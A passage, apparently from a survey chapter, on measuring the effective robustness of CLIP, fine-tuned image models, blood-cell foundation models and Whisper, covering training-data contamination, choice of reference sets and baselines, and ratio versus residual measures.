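| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.33% | 22.99% |

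The model trained on data pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.34% on ImageNet. The line fitted to ImageNet models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for that score, so the model still had about 31 points of effective robustness, compared with about 36 before pruning. The cruder line through a single ResNet-101 predicts about 20%, which would leave 25 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images highly similar to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and they credited the rest to the scale and diversity of its training data.

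However, the pruning rule leaves many similar images in the training data, because it matches LAION to ImageNet on the closest image to each test image but not on the number of fairly close ones. About 8.9 million of the remaining LAION images were within 10% of the cut-off for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 images in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the data. They left open whether CLIP could learn to recognise a sketched dog from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

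### Removing the renditions

The 2024 study tried to remove every rendition, whether or not it resembled a test image. An annotator sorted 19,000 LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures, such as cartoons, as renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and made them strict enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted for a category belonged there.

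From LAION-200M, the classifiers extracted 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). The other 64% were left out because their classification was too uncertain. The test sets also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 hand-labelled ImageNet-R images, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from DomainNet, a collection of labelled images in several styles.

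| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Models trained without renditions are less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them. The relative drop stayed similar as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

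The middle row controls for the absence of ambiguous images. LAION-Natural lacks both ambiguous images and clear renditions, so either absence could have caused its drop in accuracy. The mixture in the middle row also lacks ambiguous images, but its accuracy on renditions is slightly higher than the random sample's.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check whether the natural images and renditions show the same objects, so the renditions might have helped partly by showing objects that are rare in LAION-Natural. In that case, accuracy on the natural test sets should probably have risen too, but it fell slightly.

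These results overturn the earlier interpretation because the pruned data still contained many renditions. Even after pruning for all the test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions. The pruning removed 12.4 million images but only about a quarter of the clear renditions in LAION-200M. The random sample in the table reached 39.58% with an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, so 12 million were probably more than enough to learn from.

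The 2023 experiment still shows that close matches explain little of CLIP's accuracy on sketches, but not that CLIP would recognise sketches nearly as well after training only on photographs. Comparing the two studies' accuracies doesn't measure the difference directly, because 44.78% is for ImageNet-Sketch alone, while 17.81% is an average over seven test sets for a model trained on less than a third as many images.

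### The advantage on photographs

Removing the renditions barely changed CLIP's advantage on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared their CLIP models with ResNets trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet accuracy as the only reference. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural models had much less effective robustness than the LAION-200M models and were far closer to the ResNets.

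Contamination by renditions therefore cannot explain CLIP's lead on shifted photographs. Close matches between training and test images do not explain it either. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely LAION-400M and ImageNet images resembled these three test sets. LAION-400M had near-copies of only 24 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images and no ObjectNet images, and removing training images similar to these test sets changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

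The remaining possible explanations are a mismatched reference set and a real benefit from learning on more varied photographs. Using two reference sets removed most of the LAION models' lead on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which fits the first explanation, but the fitted plane could also have removed a lead that came from a real benefit.

The training set may also contain a subtler kind of domain contamination: photographs with the odd angles or unusual backgrounds that make ObjectNet hard. The classifiers separate photographs from renditions, but they don't separate these photographs from ordinary ones. Removing them would require a clear definition of the style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted in 2023 that it is unclear how the images in ImageNet-A form a separate domain.

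Domain contamination and the choice of reference set are harder to tell apart for drawings and paintings. If the LAION reference set is typical of LAION, roughly 8% to 14% of its images are renditions. The two-reference plane would then count some skill with renditions as ordinary accuracy, which could partly explain why the LAION models' lead on ImageNet-R disappeared.

A second reference set made only of LAION photographs would help separate the two effects. If familiarity with renditions matters, models trained on all of LAION should then be above the plane on ImageNet-R, while models trained on LAION-Natural should be close to it. The LAION-Natural models already exist, so this would mainly require labelling the reference set and refitting the plane.

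### Familiar styles and varied styles

Removing all renditions from the training data makes the data less varied, as well as removing images in the test set's style. A model that has learned from paintings and clip art may handle sketches better even if it has never seen one, and that would be real generalisation. The drop from 39.58% to 17.81% includes the loss of this benefit, so it may overstate how much CLIP depends on having seen the test set's particular style.

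Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two effects. They trained small CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions and other natural images, then added DomainNet images in various styles while keeping the training sets similar in size. They tested all the models on classifying sketches from the same fixed group of classes.

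| Images added to the natural ones | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of different classes that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of different classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3% |

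Other styles alone raised accuracy by 10.6 points, more than two fifths of the 24.8 points gained when the training data also included sketches of the tested classes. The proportions could be quite different at web scale, but the result makes it unsafe to attribute the whole drop in the LAION-Natural experiment to lost familiarity with the test style. The benefit of variety also has limits, as Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP generalised poorly to Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles, even after training on all the other styles.

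The table also helps answer the question about cats and dogs. Training on sketches of other objects raised accuracy from 30.1% to 36.9% when those objects were not possible answers, but lowered it slightly when they were. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut, treating anything sketched as one of the classes it has seen sketched. So partial contamination can raise or lower a score, and the share of sketches in the training data is not enough to predict the effect.

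### Altered ImageNet photographs

Another way to check for familiarity is to compare test sets that probably resemble web images with ones that probably don't. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, a pilot study from 2024, tested CLIP on seven natural shifts and three synthetic ones made by altering ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-P applies small changes step by step, and Stylized ImageNet replaces the original textures with those of paintings.

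CLIP's advantage appeared only on the natural shifts. With a ResNet-50 as its image network, for instance, CLIP scored 60.51% on ImageNet-R, compared with 35.05% for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, although it was 16 points less accurate on ImageNet itself. On the synthetic sets, the CLIP models were less accurate than the corresponding ImageNet models. This is expected given their lower ImageNet scores, though the study describes it as a drop in robustness. Effective robustness is the more relevant measure, and outside the natural shifts CLIP's was only comparable to that of the ImageNet models.

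The study's hypothesis was that CLIP had seen images like those in the natural sets but not like those in the synthetic ones. To test this, the study removed test images that closely matched pictures in YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that contains YFCC-15M. Accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet.

This is weak evidence. YFCC100M is a proxy for CLIP's unreleased training data and could supply only part of it, and both YFCC100M and ImageNet-V2 draw their images from Flickr. The removed images may also have been easy for every model. If ImageNet models lose just as much accuracy on the cleaned test set, CLIP's effective robustness has not changed.

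The choice of reference set could explain the missing advantage as well as familiarity does. The synthetic sets are made from ImageNet's own test photographs, so the advantage that ImageNet models have on ImageNet probably carries over to the synthetic sets. In the simplified model, web accuracy would then have little weight in predicting shifted accuracy (wy near zero), and the apparent gain from using ImageNet as the reference would almost disappear.

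Familiarity also doesn't explain the ImageNet-C results well. If web images already contain such corruptions, as *LAION-C* points out, CLIP should have had an advantage on ImageNet-C, but the pilot study found none. Perhaps such images are too rare to help much, or LAION contains more of them than the training data of the pilot study's CLIP models.

### Test sets designed to be new

Because web-scale training data are hard to clean, some researchers have tried to build test sets that are unfamiliar to web-trained models. One approach is to select images that existing models handle badly. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that the usual method of testing on unseen categories no longer works for vision-language models, because their training data are mostly undisclosed and cover an open-ended range of concepts. They instead look for objects that are peripheral to the scene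 or have an unusual form. Several CLIP-like models score how well each object's name fits its image, and people check the objects that the models flag. The benchmark has about 40,000 image-object pairs, and its hard part consists of the roughly 18,000 that all the models flagged.

A test set made of images that CLIP-like models get wrong is useful for finding failures but unsuitable for comparing effective robustness between groups of models. An object can be hard to recognise because it is small or half hidden, even if the training data contain thousands of similar examples. The selection also disadvantages CLIP-like models, just as ImageNet-A disadvantages the ResNet-50 used to choose its images.

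In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) use a related method to split five existing collections of test images. They measure how well a CLIP model matches each image to its correct class name before fine-tuning, and call the poorly matched images "out-of-pretraining". Fine-tuned models did very well on the best-matched images but could score almost zero on the worst-matched ones. This match score predicted the models' accuracy much better than similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M did.

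This is a useful warning that a similar training image does not guarantee successful learning. But the split has the same limitation as *OODBench*. A poor match shows that the model did not learn to recognise the image, though it may still have seen one like it in training. Teterwak and colleagues say that they make no assumption about why an image is well matched.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) changes the model instead of the test set, using "unlearning" to make CLIP forget some styles. This takes far less compute than retraining on cleaned data. The unlearned model would need to be compared with models that never saw the style, such as those trained on LAION-Natural, because unlearning could leave some knowledge behind or damage related skills.

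*LAION-C* comes closest to a set that is new by construction. Its six distortions, each applied at five strengths, include rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers and breaking it into bent vertical lines. Models choose among 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". They improve greatly with further training, which shows that most of the images still contain enough information to classify them.

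The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that its benchmark is newer to LAION-trained models than ImageNet-C is. LAION images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions were easy to find, models scored lower on LAION-C, and a standard measure of the distance between image collections put LAION-C further from LAION (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). The lower scores are weak evidence, because a distortion can be hard without being new. The distance is better evidence, but it compares whole collections, so it cannot rule out that LAION contains some mosaics or glitched pictures.

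The best model averaged 67.5% on these images, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 human observers, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. Some current models can therefore handle distortions they probably never saw in training, although the benchmark's creators suspect that these models sometimes rely on the background when the object is mostly covered.

It is less clear whether web training gives an advantage at equal ImageNet accuracy. Two vision transformers of the same size class scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet. The one pretrained as a CLIP model on LAION reached 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet reached 47.1%. But the CLIP model divides images into coarser patches, which could matter a great deal for distortions that break up fine detail. One pair is also not enough to settle the question, because LAION-C accuracy ranged from 42.3%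 to 57.8% among larger CLIP-trained models with ImageNet scores between 87.6% and 88.6%.

LAION-C also doesn't report a result for zero-shot CLIP that could be compared with earlier ones. The CLIP models in its published results had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and its distorted images are made from ImageNet test photographs, which again favours models trained on ImageNet. Testing zero-shot models on newly taken photographs with the same distortions would avoid both problems. The undistorted photographs could then serve as a reference set equally new to every model.

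## Choosing a baseline for pre-trained models that are then adapted

Developers often train an image classifier first on a large general collection of images (*pre-training*), then on labelled images for a particular task (*fine-tuning*). To compare models with different pre-training data, researchers can fine-tune them all on one dataset, such as ImageNet, and use its test set as the only reference. This is simpler than building a reference set for each data source. They fit the baseline to models trained *from scratch* on the same dataset, which start from random weights and learn from no other images. Effective robustness then measures how much pre-training adds to shifted accuracy at a given reference accuracy.

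A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet has been trained on the same labelled images as the baseline models, so a lack of ImageNet training no longer lowers its reference accuracy. But its pre-training still differs from theirs, and it retains some of what it learned there.

Suppose, in the earlier example with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises a web-trained model's ImageNet accuracy from 50% to 73.1% while its accuracy on web images stays at 73.1%. Under the rule without a real advantage, Z = 0.6X + 0.4Y − 0.5, its shifted accuracy is 62.2%. A from-scratch model with the same ImageNet accuracy scores 50% on web images and 52.5% on the shifted set. The web-trained model therefore has 9.7 points of effective robustness, down from 18.6 before fine-tuning, although every model follows the same rule.

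Those 9.7 points matter to a developer deciding whether to start from a pre-trained network, but they would disappear with a two-reference baseline.

### Where pre-training helps

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) used a baseline of models trained from scratch to find out which shifts pre-training helps with. They fitted the baseline on the probit scale to 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch, then compared its predictions with the results of 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. No pre-trained model was more than 1.80 points above the baseline on ImageNet-V2, but some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch.

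The ImageNet-V2 result agrees with the two-reference evaluation, where every group of zero-shot CLIP models averaged within one percentage point of the plane. On sketches, the two methods give different results because the from-scratch baseline does not account for accuracy on web images.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference between the two shifts with a linear classifier. Suppose that all the reference photographs show daytime scenes. Training changes only the weights for features that occur in those photographs, and with enough training these weights reach the same values from any starting point. The weights for features that never occur keep their initial values:

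final weights = weights determined by the reference data + initial weights in directions the reference data do not cover

Pre-training sets the initial weights, so it can improve accuracy on night photographs. In this linear model, it cannot correct a bias in the daytime photographs, such as most of the dogs being outdoors. This suggests that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the reference data, but does not help when the reference data are biased.

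To test this on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet photographs by mixing 25% of a colour into every pixel. In one version, half of the training images had a colour specific to their class and the other half had a random colour, so the tint was a misleading clue. In the other, the training images had no tint. The shifted test images had random tints in both versions. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness when the training tints were misleading, but a substantial amount when the training images had no tint.

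This is strong evidence because the two versions differ in the reference data but not in how the shifted images look. However, the baseline is narrower than the one for natural shifts because it uses only one network design, trained from scratch and measured at successive stages of training. The gain was also somewhat larger when 90% of the training images had the misleading colour. Random tints were then rare enough in training that handling them may have required some extrapolation.

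For the natural shifts, a classifier separated test images that could pass for ImageNet pictures from those that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pre-trained models' gains were much larger on the second group. Giving more weight to its easier images, so that both groups were equally difficult, reduced but did not remove the difference. The comparison is less precise for sketches because only 162 of the 50,889 could pass for ImageNet pictures, so a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of up to four percentage points.

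"Extrapolation" here means going beyond ImageNet, not beyond all the data the model was trained on. LAION contains many sketches, so if a model was pre-trained on it, the gain on ImageNet-Sketch may come partly from training on similar images.

A small, well-designed fine-tuning set can sometimes correct a bias that pre-training leaves in place. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a clue to hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of four groups, such as blond men, against overall accuracy. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was barely above the baseline set by models trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned the same model on just 64 images, made up of 32 photographs of women and 32 copies edited to change the hair colour. The model became much more robust and remained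 accurate. The baseline models were trained on random samples of 5% to 100% of the biased collection, so this gain combines the effects of pre-training and better fine-tuning data.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model's effective robustness also depends on when its training stops. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) took networks pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal image collection, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet, testing them after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness rose and then declined, and on ImageNet-V2 it had vanished by the end of fine-tuning. Networks trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any stage.

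Effective robustness declined even though the models' accuracy was still rising on both test sets. Their predicted accuracy on the shifted test set rose faster than their actual accuracy, as it did when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet.

Part of the peak may come from the same mismatch that affects zero-shot CLIP. Midway through fine-tuning, a network has only partly adapted to ImageNet, so its ImageNet score may understate its general ability. Andreassen and colleagues also tested a network trained on JFT but not on ImageNet, by matching JFT's categories to ImageNet's. Although it had learned from labels instead of captions, it had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, at a different ImageNet accuracy.

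The models at the peak correctly classified 10% of the images that every model in the comparison collection got wrong. This shows that pre-training gave them abilities the other models lacked, but it doesn't show that they generalise better than their accuracy on the pre-training data would predict.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly found that a CLIP model fine-tuned briefly or with a low learning rate kept substantial effective robustness, even when the tints in the training images were misleading. However, its accuracy was generally lower on both test sets. Their conclusion that pre-training does not correct bias therefore applies to models fine-tuned for high reference accuracy.

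Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, found no such rise and fall in a different task, identifying 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The reference set came from the same cameras as the training images, and the shifted set came from other cameras. The models' distances from the baseline showed no particular trend over 12 passes of fine-tuning.

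This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the baseline for this check came from models pre-trained on ImageNet, not models trained from scratch. The flat distances show only that the models stayed close to the usual line for pre-trained models. If that line approaches the from-scratch line at high scores, effective robustness measured against models trained from scratch would still shrink during fine-tuning.

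For their main experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues compared the lines directly and varied the pre-training data. The number of images mattered most:

| Pre-training data | Robustness after fine-tuning on wildlife photographs |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ImageNet images | About the same as from scratch |
| 25,000 ImageNet images | Clearly better than from scratch |
| ImageNet's animal classes or its object classes, about 600,000 images each | About equal to each other, and much better than from scratch |
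| All of ImageNet, with labels merged into 5 broad classes | Worse than with the original 1,000 labels, but still clearly better than from scratch |

The 25,000 pre-training images are about a fifth as many as the 129,000 wildlife photographs used for fine-tuning. The equal results for animals and objects suggest that pre-training does more than show the model what it will later have to recognise. But ordinary photographs gave much more robustness than ten times as many computer-generated fractals, so the kind of image still mattered.

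This may be consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the source of CLIP's training data matters more than the amount, because the importance of quantity may differ between the two settings. Their CLIP models had to classify ImageNet pictures using only what they had learned from the web, while the wildlife models learned the task itself during fine-tuning.

The CLIP models in *Interpreting CLIP* kept a reduced but significant gain after fine-tuning on ImageNet, for almost all of the pre-training sets. In the 2022 result from Andreassen and colleagues, the gain on ImageNet-V2 vanished. The difference is at least partly due to the choice of shifted test sets, since *Interpreting CLIP* averages over five sets that include sketches and other renditions. Andreassen and colleagues also noted that some gain could remain at the end of training on other shifts.

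An average over several shifted sets can hide where pre-training helps. It is more useful to report results for each set, along with the reference accuracy at which they were measured. Methods such as WiSE-FT, which kept some effective robustness even when measured against two reference sets, also need to be compared with ordinary fine-tuning at similar reference accuracy.

### Reference scores that are almost equal

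A baseline needs models with clearly different reference scores, but pre-trained models can all do so well on the reference task that their scores barely differ. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) ran into this problem in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, which tested 15 pre-trained networks on photographs of white blood cells. They left each network unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, using images from one dataset, Acevedo. The test images came from Acevedo and from three datasets made with other equipment.

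The performance metric was macro-F1, which gives every cell type equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On Acevedo, all 15 networks scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other datasets, they scored between 0.25 and 0.70.

No baseline could be informative here. DinoBloom-S, Lunit-DINO and Phikon, for example, all scored 0.995 on Acevedo, but 0.671, 0.609 and 0.410 on the MLL23 dataset. Any baseline predicts the same MLL23 score for all three, so the differences in their effective robustness are the differences in their MLL23 scores. Sharma and Tapadiva concluded that effective robustness was uninformative in their comparison and that comparing the networks' rankings on each dataset was better.

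The logit transformation stretches the top of the accuracy scale but does not solve the problem. On the logit scale, going from 98% to 99.7% accuracy is as large a step as going from 50% to 87%. But the Acevedo test set has only about 3,100 images, so those two higher accuracies correspond to roughly 62 and 9 errors. A few difficult or mislabelled images can therefore greatly change a strong model's logit accuracy. The Acevedo ranking also predicted the MLL23 ranking poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.27.

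To check whether the reference scores vary enough to fit a baseline, researchers can compare their spread with their sampling error, on the scale used for the fit. They can then test whether the baseline predicts accuracy under distribution shift better than a constant would, using models left out of the fit. If it does not, they should report that accuracy directly or find a harder reference set.

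Training baseline models on smaller samples can also widen their range of scores. For a satellite-image task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained 100 networks from scratch on between 25% and 100% of the data. This approach works only if the baseline still reaches the scores of the pre-trained models. In the blood-cell study, the one network trained from scratch scored 0.908 on Acevedo, well below all 15 pre-trained networks, so a from-scratch baseline would have had to be extrapolated beyond its data. Large networks can also be hard to train from scratch. *Interpreting CLIP* has no from-scratch version of its largest network because attempts to train one on ImageNet did not converge.

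### Ratios, residuals and the choice of baseline models

Some studies use "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy. This ratio needs no baseline, but it can lead to the opposite conclusion from the *residual*, which is actual minus predicted shifted accuracy.

This is because the ratio usually rises with general accuracy. In the first invented example, a model on the baseline with 75% reference accuracy has 60% shifted accuracy, a ratio of 0.80. Another model on the baseline with 90% reference accuracy has 81.8% shifted accuracy, a ratio of 0.91. The second model looks more robust by the ratio, although both have a residual of zero.

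*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) gives a real example. Ponnock trained small networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, in three ways. Some started from random weights, and others from the weights of a pre-trained "teacher" network and were fine-tuned. The rest, the "students", also started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which describe how much each part of an image influences the processing of the others.

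Training stopped automatically when reference accuracy levelled off, which happened at very different times for different students. Across 15 student runs, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of +0.978. Ponnock then repeated the analysis with residuals, using three different baseline populations. The table gives the correlations, along with the fine-tuned networks' lead over the students for three pairs of runs. The leads in the first row are differences in the ratio, and the others are in probit units, so only their signs are comparable.

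| Measure and baseline population | Correlation with length of training | Lead, pair 1 | Lead, pair 2 | Lead, pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, no baseline | +0.978 | +0.0575 | +0.0323 | +0.0181 |
| Residual, all 24 networks | −0.562 | −0.0181 | −0.0122 | +0.0525 |
| Residual, fine-tuned and from-scratch networks | −0.854 | −0.0841 | −0.0464 | +0.0421 |
| Residual, the same plus three students | −0.689 | −0.0335 | −0.0255 | +0.0515 |

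With every baseline, the correlation becomes negative and two of the three leads change sign. Students trained for longer were more accurate on shifted images, but the improvement was smaller than their higher reference accuracy predicted.

The residuals are also unreliable, because the baselines are weak. Ponnock cautions that 24 networks with reference accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too few to determine the line well. The baseline for fine-tuned and from-scratch networks is weaker still, because it rests on only six networks in two tight clusters. The three from-scratch networks scored about 85% on ImageNet-100, and the three fine-tuned ones about 89%. The fine-tuned networks also benefited from pre-training, so fitting a line through both clusters attributes that benefit to higher reference accuracy and makes the line too steep.

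ImageNet-Sketch shows the effect. The next table uses accuracies calculated from Ponnock's results and a probit line through the averages of the two clusters.

| Student's training stopped after | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Sketch accuracy | Ratio | Predicted sketch accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 passes | 82.5% | 32.7% | 0.40 | 21.6% | 11.1 points |
| 220 passes | 86.1% | 35.3% | 0.41 | 29.8% | 5.5 points |
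| 290 passes | 88.0% | 39.5% | 0.45 | 35.4% | 4.1 points |

The ratio rises while the residual falls by more than half. A baseline fitted only to from-scratch networks would avoid the excessive slope, but the three available networks differ by less than 0.4 points in reference accuracy, far too little to fit a line. Compared with these three, the first student's sketch accuracy is high for its reference accuracy. It scores at least 5 points higher than each of them on sketches, although it is about 2 points less accurate on ImageNet-100.

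Comparing models at equal reference accuracy avoids the choice between ratio and residual, because both then rank the models by shifted accuracy. Ponnock used copies of the networks saved throughout training to compare fine-tuned networks and students at about 88% reference accuracy. The three differences in the ratio were +0.0037, −0.0030 and +0.0049, so the fine-tuned networks' lead almost disappeared. Letting the students finish their planned 300 passes had a similar effect, reducing the leads to 0.0044, 0.0013 and 0.0110.

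Where models cannot be matched in this way, researchers should report which measure they use and repeat the fit with different baseline populations. If the sign of the result changes, the data do not support a claim about effective robustness. A baseline meant to measure the benefit of pre-training should also exclude pre-trained models, because they would move the fitted line towards the models under test.

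### Shifted test sets in the pre-training data

Fine-tuning every model on the same data does not ensure that the shifted test set is equally new to all of them. In the blood-cell study, the DinoBloom networks had been pre-trained on all three shifted datasets but not on Acevedo, the reference dataset.

The overlap with MLL23 was easy to miss because the DinoBloom paper listed the collection under another name. Sharma and Tapadiva identified the collection as the same set of 41,906 images from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. Checking for overlap therefore means comparing each dataset's origin and size as well as its name.

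To see how much such exposure could raise a score, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned DINOv2-S, a general-purpose network, on labelled images from Matek, one of the shifted datasets. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on Acevedo as before.

| Test set | Macro-F1 before exposure to Matek | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Acevedo (reference) | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| Matek | 0.497 | 0.778 |
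| MLL23 | 0.614 | 0.761 |

The score on Matek rose by 0.281, while the reference score barely changed. About half of the increase probably came from learning to distinguish blood cells in general, since the score on MLL23 also rose, by about 0.148. The remaining 0.133 is a rough estimate of the benefit of having seen Matek's images. This may overstate the benefit for DinoBloom, which learned from images without labels.

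DinoBloom's results show no clear benefit from seeing a dataset in pre-training. DinoBloom-L ranked first on Acevedo but only 10th of 15 on MLL23, which it had seen in pre-training. When Sharma and Tapadiva reversed the roles of the datasets, the DinoBloom networks transferred best to Acevedo, which they had not seen. But Acevedo is also easier, so these results cannot separate the effect of exposure from differences in difficulty. Pre-training the same DinoBloom network with and without MLL23 would measure the effect directly.

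## Judging models whose training data are not disclosed

The two-reference method needs a matching test set for each source of training data, so it does not work directly for models whose developers keep that data private. Examples include OpenAI's original CLIP models and its speech recogniser, Whisper.

Publishing the data would not fully solve the problem, because a web-scale mixture may have no single suitable test set. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts, including about 117,000 hours in languages other than English and another 125,000 hours of non-English speech paired with English translations. A random sample would match the training data, but a model's score on it would depend heavily on how common each language is. A sample of English speech alone would be better for comparing Whisper with English-only recognisers, and the choice between the two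 samples can change the result.

### Whisper's lead at equal LibriSpeech error

LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings, has played much the same role in speech recognition as ImageNet has in vision. Performance is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Whisper zero-shot and used LibriSpeech as the reference set for judging its effective robustness.

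The main comparison in "Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" is between Whisper's largest model and a version of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on LibriSpeech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's standard test set. On 13 other test sets, the average error rate was 29.3% for wav2vec and 12.8% for Whisper. Whisper's error rate was lower by 55.2% when the percentage reductions on each set were averaged. On Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, wav2vec's error rate was 29.9% and Whisper's was 9.0%. The difference was smallest on a harder set of LibriSpeech recordings, where wav2vec's error rate was 6.2% and Whisper's was 5.2%.

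Radford and colleagues attribute the result to differences in training. A person who transcribes LibriSpeech has usually had no training on it, so the test measures how well that person handles unfamiliar material. A model trained on LibriSpeech is tested on the same kind of recordings it was extensively trained on, whereas Whisper's situation is closer to the person's.

The reference-set argument also rests on this premise. If the test set behind the 2.7% score is in-distribution for wav2vec but out-of-distribution for Whisper, the two models are not equally good at recognising speech in general, and Whisper should be expected to do better on other test sets. The comparison does not show how much of Whisper's lead exceeds that expected advantage.

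The size of the lead also depends on the comparison model. According to the paper's full results, five models trained on LibriSpeech had error rates between 2.0% and 3.0% on that dataset, but their average error rates on the other 13 sets ranged from 23.7% to 46.3%. Whisper's average of 12.8% is 46% to 72% lower than theirs.

A model can have such a lead without being tested zero-shot. NVIDIA trained one on a mixture of speech collections that included LibriSpeech, and its word error rate was 2.1% on LibriSpeech and averaged 12.0% on the other test sets. A model trained only on LibriSpeech also had a 2.1% error rate there, but averaged 33.1% on the others. Some of these other test sets probably come from collections in NVIDIA's mixture. Whisper's training data may also contain phone calls and meetings like those in the test sets, but outsiders cannot check.

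Neither text standardisation nor leaked test transcripts explain much of Whisper's lead. Radford and colleagues developed Whisper alongside the software that standardises spelling and number formats, and found that the software favoured Whisper on three of the test sets. Leaving those three out raises the average reduction slightly, to 56.8%. They removed overlapping transcripts from the training data for only one test set, TED-LIUM, which consists of TED talks. The reduction there was 61.9%, so the lead does not depend on leaked transcripts.

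### Changing the reference set for Whisper

The published error rates allow a rough test of the reference-set argument. Of the models trained on LibriSpeech, a stronger version of wav2vec 2.0 has the lowest average error on the other collections. For each reference set, the table pairs this model with the Whisper model whose error rate on that set is closest to its own. The last two columns give average error rates on the remaining test sets, excluding all LibriSpeech recordings.

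| Reference set | wav2vec, reference error | Whisper model and its reference error | wav2vec, error elsewhere | Whisper, error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 1.8% | Large V2, 2.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% |
| Common Voice | 19.9% | Base (English-only), 19.0% | 25.0% | 18.4% |
| Fleurs (read sentences) | 10.2% | Base, 10.1% | 25.9% | 21.5% |
| TED-LIUM | 7.4% | Tiny, 7.0% | 26.2% | 27.8% |
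| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 13.0% | Tiny, 12.7% | 25.7% | 27.3% |

With LibriSpeech as the reference, Whisper makes 45% fewer errors on other test sets than the LibriSpeech-trained model, even though it makes more errors on LibriSpeech itself. The lead shrinks to 26% with Common Voice as the reference and 17% with Fleurs. With TED talks or parliamentary speeches as the reference, the LibriSpeech-trained model does slightly better. Shi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between ImageNet and YFCC.

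These comparisons use single pairs of models rather than fitted baselines, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little. The results vary much more with the choice of reference set. Talks and speeches may be common in web audio with transcripts, so TED-LIUM and VoxPopuli may favour Whisper just as LibriSpeech favours wav2vec. Without access to the training data, we cannot tell which row gives the fairest comparison.

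This argument doesn't matter to someone who needs a transcription system, because Whisper's largest model has a lower error rate than this version of wav2vec on all 12 test sets outside LibriSpeech, whatever the reference set. It only affects the further claim that Whisper loses less accuracy under shift than expected for a model of its general ability.

### Losses on different texts

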